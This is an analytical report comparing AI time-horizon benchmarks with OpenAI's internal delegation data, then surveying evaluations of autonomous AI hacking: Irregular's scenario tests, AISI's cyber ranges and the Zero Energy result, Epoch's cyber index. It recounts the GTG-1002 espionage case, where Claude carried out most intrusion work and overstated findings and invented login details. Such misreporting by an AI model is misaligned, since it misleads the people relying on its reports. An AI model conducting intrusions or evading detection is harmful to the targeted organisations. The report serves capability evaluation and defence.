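Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting models' scores on the Epoch index into the horizons that METR's tests would be expected to show. This conversion is fragile because index scores have risen roughly in a straight line between changes of trend, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to a fixed number of index points, and an error of that many points doubles or halves the estimated horizon.

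Naam responds to this objection and two others in an addendum. The first is that the index may not be the ideal measure. An error in the conversion could change his ratios considerably, but a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so the reconstruction would need to be wrong by that much for the gap to disappear.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model from any company. It explains much less of the ratio of 33, which compares how OpenAI's models do on benchmarks with how the same models do at work.

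The third objection is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so an 80% horizon could be much shorter in a company's records than on a benchmark. Impossible tasks would affect a 50% horizon less.

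Naam's ratios depend on the choice of 80%. In November, METR's leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October rates, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

Naam also argues that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than forecast, because its internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* predicts. The calculation above shows the same stagnation at 80%, but at 50% it gives a doubling time of about five months, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. His claim about the size of the gap is therefore better supported than his claim about the rate of growth.

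Several differences between the two kinds of record could explain the gap even if METR's measurements are correct. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while researchers' requests are often vague. METR also times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the code, so the same task would count as shorter. And OpenAI's unassisted rate excludes every task in which a person stepped in, whereas nobody interrupts an agent in METR's tests.

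METR has long warned that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and Naam credits it with trying to close this gap. His evidence counts less against METR than against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of real task an agent can take over. For someone deciding what to delegate today, 12 minutes at 80% success is more relevant than 26.7 hours, if their work resembles an OpenAI researcher's. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail, and he calls on it to do so.

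## The comparable shift in cybersecurity

People who break into computer networks, including those whom companies legally hire to find weaknesses before criminals do, can also use a model for single steps or for a whole operation. The model might solve one technical problem while a person runs the operation. As with end-to-end completion of a software task, a person might instead name a target and a goal, and the model would reach that goal without anyone directing the steps in between.

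Cybersecurity tests differ widely in how much of a cyber operation they cover. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The flag allows automatic scoring, much as tests do for code. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development, as Epoch AI defines it, means using a known weakness to make the software do something unauthorised. A multi-stage operation combines many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones.

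A real software weakness can still be useless to an attacker. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gives several reasons: the faulty code may not run in the version people use, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the weakness may not lead to anything valuable. The number of weaknesses a model finds is therefore a poor measure of whether it can complete an operation.

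### Irregular's evidence from 2025

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a rapid change during 2025. Part of the evidence is Cybench, which TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* describes as 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. Scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose most steeply in the second half of 2025. Some scores cover only a subset of the tasks, so the comparison is approximate. LLM Stats' *CyBench* now lists Claude Mythos Preview at 100%, so the benchmark is saturated.

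Because Cybench's tasks are public, models may have seen the answers in training. Irregular therefore also uses private exercises called Atomic Tasks, each of which tests a basic skill. The success rate on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. On hard tasks, it stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn.

The hard tasks require a model to find several weaknesses and combine them into a working exploit, so compounding across steps may explain some of the jump. On a five-step task where one failed step ends the attempt, increasing the success rate per step from 40% to 90% would raise the completion rate from 1% to 59%.

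Each point on Irregular's chart averages the best models of the time, and the harnesses also differed from one date to the next. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and harnesses together for the gains. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with Irregular, reports that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

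Outsiders can't check how hard the private tasks are. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) also reports that Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. Still, the improvement on the hard tasks is good evidence that by late 2025 models could solve difficult, well-defined exploit problems that earlier models almost never solved. It doesn't show that they could carry out whole operations.

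### The autonomy gap

Models were good at these exercises but had not caused many fully automated break-ins. Irregular attributed this to an "autonomy gap" between solving a bounded puzzle and working in a large, uncertain environment. Models often wrote correct commands and understood the output, but struggled to decide what to try next when their chosen approach failed.

Irregular described three weaknesses:

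- **Planning:** over thousands of interactions, a model has to keep its individual actions directed at the goal. Models tended to drift into unrelated tasks.
- **Keeping track of state:** a model has to remember how the network is laid out, what it has already tried and how each system responded. This becomes harder as the context window fills.
- **Recovery:** a model has to tell a small technical failure from a strategy that can't work, and change course when necessary.

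The newest models had begun to close this gap, especially with a simple harness and feedback, and could sometimes get out of straightforward dead ends. They still failed at longer operations. Irregular warned against relying on these weaknesses for safety, because better memory, tools and harnesses could reduce them.

### Testing whole scenarios

To measure the gap, Irregular built a private benchmark of longer operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* defines three levels of test:

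| Level | What the model attempts | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One skill in isolation | Basic technical ability |
| Path | Several steps along one route to a goal | Planning and decisions over a long record |
| Campaign (a full scenario) | A whole simulated operation with several routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Whether the model can adapt, recover and reach the goal |

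Irregular starts from real incidents and works out which decisions the attackers faced. It arranges these as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new environment so that a model can't rely on remembered solutions. Some environments include simulated employees with varying levels of caution, as well as monitoring tools that react to the model's actions.

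A model can do well on separate tasks and still fail to put them in order, choose the right branch or fix a problem it caused. Tests of single tasks miss these failures because every task starts from a correct state. ChainSWE's linked bugs showed the same problem in coding.

Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk of real operations. But such tests seem to overestimate the risk from a model that scores well on single tasks and can't combine its skills. They could underestimate the risk from a model that recovers well from its mistakes, or from one that can guide a beginner through a whole operation, which is one of Irregular's main concerns.

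The lowest published result is in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved no scenarios. The table compares this result with those in two other Irregular papers, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which has the latest result. The last three rows show average success rates on single tasks.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
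|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios solved at least once | None | 7 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success on scenarios | 0% | 28% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | 98% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 49% | 56% | 52% |

The scenario scores rose much more than the scores on single tasks, which were already high. Astra was also more reliable than Sol on the scenarios each could solve. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded in about 44% of its attempts on the seven scenarios it solved at least once, and Astra succeeded in about 66% on its nine.

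Small differences in the table mean little. When Irregular reported Sol's results again alongside Astra's, Sol scored 27% on the scenarios and 85% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, so the tests or their scoring had changed somewhat.

The starting score of zero is also uncertain. Irregular wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex might do better in another harness. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the ordinary GPT-5.2 did better on these scenarios than GLM-5.2, which solved none. Other models of that period may therefore have scored above zero.

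GPT-5.2-Codex scored 80% on single tasks and 0% on scenarios, a difference that Irregular calls a "composition gap". Much of it could come from failures compounding across steps. A model that completed each step 80% of the time and couldn't recover from failures would finish about 1% of 20-step operations. To find out whether planning was a separate weakness, testers would need success rates for each stage of the same scenarios, as in the comparison that Peng and colleagues propose. AISI has the same difficulty with its simulated networks, because it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked technical skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

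Scenarios also differ in what makes them hard. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a scale for rating how difficult it is to find and exploit weaknesses, intended as a framework for judgement and not an objective score. *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scale to gathering information, avoiding detection, manipulating people, and planning and coordination. Raters score what a challenge demands in each area from 0 to 10, so a scenario that is hard because of its alert defenders can have a different profile from one that is hard because of its software. SOLVE+ also combines the ratings into one number, but Irregular warns that this may mislead and recommends looking at the separate scores.

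### Which decisions people kept in GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a real operation of this kind in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

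People chose the targets and decided when Claude could go from examining a target to breaking in, whether it could use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take and keep. Between these decisions, Claude did most of the work without detailed direction. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and needed five to 20 minutes of human attention. If the shorter human times go with the shorter runs and the longer with the longer, human attention made up 3–5% of the total time.

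People also had to do some of the checking. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 falls between steered work and end-to-end completion by the standard used for software. Choosing targets is the person's job even in full delegation, so it doesn't count against Claude's autonomy. An agent that completes a task end to end must check its own work, so relying on people to check whether results are real makes Claude less autonomous. The approvals are harder to classify. The group may have kept them because Claude needed guidance or because the group wanted control over risky decisions. Anthropic's account doesn't show what would have happened without them.

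The group's own software also supplied some abilities that Irregular found lacking in models. It divided the operation into small jobs, tracked progress and moved from one phase to the next. The case therefore shows what a model and a purpose-built harness could do together.

Anthropic called the case the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", while Irregular described it as useful assistance to a skilled team that still made the key decisions. Anthropic's description better fits how much of the work was automated, and Irregular's better fits how much control people kept.

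This way of working then spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that the ability to coordinate an operation, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones.

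Security companies have since reported attacks with even less human direction. *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (The News International, 2026) reports that the security firm Sysdig documented an extortion attack in which an AI agent did everything from the break-in to the destruction of data. In November, Google described another attack, which *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) also presents as a first. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the system could attack weaknesses without a hacker directing each step, but that Google did not disclose how many organisations it had successfully attacked. Its operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person was probably still choosing the kind of target.

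### Measuring the cost of each stage

A model can make cyberattacks much easier without completing one alone. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, looks for the stages of an attack where AI could save the most time, money or expertise. It divides attacks into the seven stages of an established security model, from gathering information about a target to achieving the attacker's goal.

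The researchers examined more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used records of past incidents and experts' cost estimates to find each type's bottlenecks, the stages that are especially difficult or expensive for attackers, and tested a model on 50 private challenges related to those bottlenecks. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, so the two lines of research are not fully independent.

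The bottleneck matters because a model can be fully autonomous at a stage that takes very little skilled work. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 on one stage and two on another. A model that completes the two-hour stage without help saves two hours, while one that halves the 60-hour stage saves 30, even though a person still does much of the work.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. It could run at most 30 commands per challenge, which ruled out long operations. It often made small errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies or repeated minor variations of a failed attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The result is now out of date, but the method can still detect time savings that CyScenarioBench misses.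 GPT-5.2-Codex scored zero on whole scenarios, but it succeeded 80% of the time at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which could have saved a skilled attacker considerable time.

The method also has the opposite weakness, because savings at separate stages don't show whether a model can connect them. The bottleneck can also move as models improve. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on challenges about avoiding detection, at 40%, and worst on exploiting weaknesses, at about 6%. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exploitation and did worst on avoiding detection, at 52%. The challenges were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the reversal suggests that defenders can't assume the same stage will always be the hardest to automate.

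### Where the analogy with software fails

A coding agent usually works for the owner of the code, who wants it to succeed and gives it access to the files. The agent can run the tests, read the errors and try again. An intruder has to work out how a network is arranged, often from incomplete evidence, while the network's owner tries to keep the intruder out. Each attempt can also alert the owner.

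Retries therefore help less in an intrusion. In the earlier example, ten attempts with a 10% chance each gave a 65% chance of at least one success. If each failure also has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out for good, the chance of success falls to about 34%, even though the agent is just as skilled.

Many tests leave out this difficulty. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. CyScenarioBench includes defensive monitoring, but Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce real defences and the people behind them. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-based security testing, told Axios in July 2026 that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the lack of realistic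 defenders is a real limitation.

In other ways, intrusion is easier to complete than software work. Nobody has to maintain the result, so an attacker may not care about clumsy code that a software project would reject. Many criminals can also choose among targets. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would be a poor choice for repairing one program, but against 1,000 organisations it would break into about 50. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Matthews that attackers were mostly still using known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

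Stealth also matters less to some attackers than to others. According to Otto, the automated tools that Google found leave obvious traces even when they succeed. A thief who needs only an hour in any poorly protected network may accept that, but a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry for a year cannot. An agent could therefore take over the thief's work long before the spy's.

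## Measuring autonomy in cybersecurity

AISI, the UK government institute that tests leading AI models, has published two measures of how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone. One is a time horizon, which AISI calculates from many separate tasks, much as METR does for software. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model gets a goal and must complete the whole operation. AISI began building its own ranges because it found capture-the-flag exercises too limited. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes those exercises as unrealistic, not very complex and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use.

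### Time horizons for single skills

In AISI's "narrow" tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the full suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. The hardest usually require an expert with ten or more years of experience.

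AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how AISI converts its results into a time horizon. AISI focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, while METR usually reports the length for 50%. AISI has measured human times for just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, whereas METR uses substitutes for measured times on 29% of its tasks. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that results for old and new models stay comparable.

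Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This is far shorter than METR's figures, but much of the difference could come from measuring at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. On the curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so 16 minutes at 80% would be roughly 80 minutes at 50%.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate means a little less than threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Both estimates come from lines fitted to a small number of models, so a few strong new releases can change them considerably. However, when AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

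AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. The two organisations use different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth comes from an oddity in AISI's suite.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. At the February rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 39 minutes in six months. Mythos, which Anthropic announced about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in every attempt at tasks that take experts more than eight hours. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

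### A test with too few failures

The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit.

This left AISI with too few tasks that the best models still failed, the same problem METR had that month. The data couldn't show how quickly performance declines on tasks longer than 12 hours. AISI also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so their lengths were uncertain.

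AISI found that without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. But the limit also affects what the horizon measures. A model that learns to do the same work with fewer tokens will get a longer horizon, even if it can't solve anything new. The horizon also leaves out any ability that depends on a very large token budget. AISI reports that recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably understates their ability more than that of older models, and the measured trend may be too shallow.

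### Lyptus Research's horizons and the effect of tokens

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, has made a separate estimate. Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* describes the study as an extension of METR's method based on work with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours.

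The recent doubling time is close to AISI's 4.7 months, although Lyptus used a different success rate. The horizons are much less stable. In an earlier round of the work in June 2025 (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*), the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and a doubling time of about five months. Eight months of growth at that rate would give about 18 minutes, not three hours. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in the method, unless the models improved far faster than either trend estimate. Peters had listed single-shot testing and the human time estimates among the first study's weaknesses.

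Lyptus also measured how much its result depended on the token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that when the researchers reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with ten million tokens, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same gain would take about ten months of model progress. Anyone who compares two published horizons without checking the token budgets could easily attribute the effect of a larger budget to a better model.

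Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, rerunning its failures raises its expected success rate to 75% with no increase in the token budget. The effect of a second attempt is probably smaller in practice, because METR's data show that agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. But rerunning only the failures can only raise the score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

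### Scoring a whole operation

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from gathering information to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The second, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to find weaknesses that AISI planted.

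AISI scores models on these ranges by counting how many steps they complete and how many attempts reach the end. The step count can show progress among models that never finish, while completion shows whether a model can do the whole operation.

The completion rate and the average number of steps completed can give different impressions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Since three attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The average of 22 therefore doesn't describe a typical attempt, because Mythos usually stopped well short of step 22 when it didn't finish.

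Because errors compound, a small improvement at each step can also greatly increase the number of completed operations. If an operation had 32 equally hard steps and a model could not recover from a failed step, the model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to complete 30% of its attempts and 98.4% to complete 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completions.

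Results on the ranges, like those on the narrow tasks, depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks, and Mythos's average number of completed steps was still rising at that limit. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. An attempt that ends at step 18 may therefore have run out of tokens before reaching the limit of the model's ability.

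### One model, two verdicts

AISI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks after Mythos, and the two looked about equal. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows that both averaged around 22 steps with 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the hardest narrow tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That lead means little, because AISI had reported 73% for Mythos on expert-level tasks in April.

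AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version of the same model saved after further training. Its results changed the comparison:

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

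The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because even if both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. A model with a 30% chance of success would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, the improvement was probably real.

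AISI found that the first Mythos checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office IT. It did not get far enough for the result to show whether Mythos could attack industrial equipment.

The newer checkpoint had the same product name as the old one. AISI concluded that large gains in capability can happen without a new release. A table of results by model name could therefore be out of date without any company announcement, and a chart that dates each result by the model's launch would put the gain in the wrong month.

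### Where the two methods disagree

Some models rank differently on the narrow tasks than on the ranges. In July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the range. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 there until step 11, then stalled.

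The narrow tasks alone made both models look closer to completing an operation than they were. AISI has far fewer ranges than tasks, so it treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence. Still, the results agree with those from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where models also did much better on separate tasks than on whole scenarios.

Mythos solved narrow tasks of eight to 12 hours on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. Its newer checkpoint, with 100 million tokens, finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range operation, only six times in ten. The extra length may explain part of the drop, and AISI estimated the 20 hours instead of timing people. But The Last Ones also requires a model to connect many results from different machines, which a self-contained task doesn't test.

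A cyber time horizon is better as an early sign of a capability shift than as proof of one. It can show how quickly models are mastering longer and harder parts of an attack, but not whether a model can combine those parts. Completing a cyber range, which is a simulated network, does show this, but only for that network. AISI leaves ranges out of its horizon estimates because two are too few to give a trend.

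By the summer, The Last Ones was also becoming too easy. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole range.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next ranges without some of these advantages for the attacker. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, notes that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

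Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to discover whether there is any way in. The main score is whether it reaches the goal, whereas in The Last Ones the designers know that a solution exists and can count a model's steps along it. AISI told the models that the goal in Zero Energy was administrative control of the research part of the network, and gave them no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at AISI's cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. Its chief executive wrote in a post that the models "blew through"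 AISI's tests on the first try (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

Zero Energy therefore went from unsolved to fully solved between one of OpenAI's models and its successor. Twelve successes out of 12 still leave room for some unreliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would win all 12 about one time in 20. But the success rate can no longer separate the two Astra models. Only their speed and cost can:

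| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 11 of 11 finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | $429 | $168 |

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared that time with the five months AISI needed to build the Zero Energy range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take, so it can't be used to place Zero Energy on a time-horizon scale. AISI says the range is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

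*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens. That is 29 times the limit on AISI's narrow tasks, so a tester who applied that limit to the range would probably have recorded only failures.

AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which required less of it because a model could finish them by finding weaknesses the designers had put there. The change may therefore reflect the new test as well as the new models.

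These attempts count as end-to-end completion by the standard used for software, because AISI chose the target and the goal but nobody directed the steps for reaching that goal. In GTG-1002, by contrast, people decided when Claude could move to the next stage.

Zero Energy also gives outside support to OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", its highest category of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model reached this category because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. One criterion for the rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI's results show the models doing this on one simulated target. A category like this can show that a model has passed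 a threshold, but not how often it succeeds or how far past the threshold it is.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports results on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

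### Defenders, starting points and safeguards

The ranges AISI reported on in May were undefended, so models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The results therefore can't show whether anyone would have caught them. AISI planned to add monitoring, automated protection and real-time responses to attacks.

Zero Energy runs automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watches for an attack and responds. This gap matters more because the attempts took so long. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt and more than 42 hours to notice GPT-6 Astra's. In Irregular's separate tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection only about half the time, so scores might be much lower on a range with active defenders.

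AISI's ranges leave out active defenders, but there is a little evidence on how much they help. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. The wide spread suggests that the result depends heavily on the network, and Alias Robotics is promoting its own technology.

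Both early ranges also begin inside the network, so completing one doesn't test the first part of a real operation, which is getting in. Zero Energy was meant to test this, but AISI misconfigured the network. The models could reach internal systems that should have been closed to them, although they had no login details. AISI therefore treats the Zero Energy results as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

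Zero Energy differs from a typical company in other ways. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real employees. According to Thesis9, this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it isn't clear whether a larger network would be harder.

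AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. In public use, these safeguards restrict help with hacking, and OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to approved security users. The results therefore show what the models can do without the restrictions that ordinary customers face.

Some of the limits mean that the results may understate what the models can do. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz reports that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

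## Cyber indices and records from real systems

Hacking tests quickly become too easy. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Researchers can respond by combining many tests into one scale, so that hard new tests still separate the models when the old ones no longer do. They can also look for a model's effects in real software, where people find and publish security flaws whether or not anyone is running a test.

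### One scale from about fifteen tests

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into the Cyber-ECI, a version of its general index for this field. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. They include Cybench, AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, and Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence.

The usual way to build such a scale resembles item response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

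score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and a computer looks for the values that best fit all the published scores together. Suppose s is 1 and two models' abilities differ by one point. On an easy test, with a difficulty four points below the weaker model's ability, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. On a test as difficult as the stronger model is able, they score 27% and 50%. Anyone who saw only the easy test would call the models equal. The two models don't even need to take the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together.

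The scale needs a realistic ceiling for each test. ExploitGym tests models on 898 real flaws but estimates that only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the required way. Epoch therefore set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws, so a model that exploits 292 scores 50% instead of 33%. The 65% figure was a guess, but Epoch found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

Other choices limit what the index can show about whole operations. Some of the benchmarks score a single attempt, while others count a success if any of eight, 12 or 16 attempts works, so their scores show little about reliability. The index scores AISI's ranges by the average number of steps completed. It omits Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI didn't publish the average for those attempts.

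The leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, reaching in April a level predicted for November, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Both models were clearly ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

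### Whether Mythos was a leap

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it under Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

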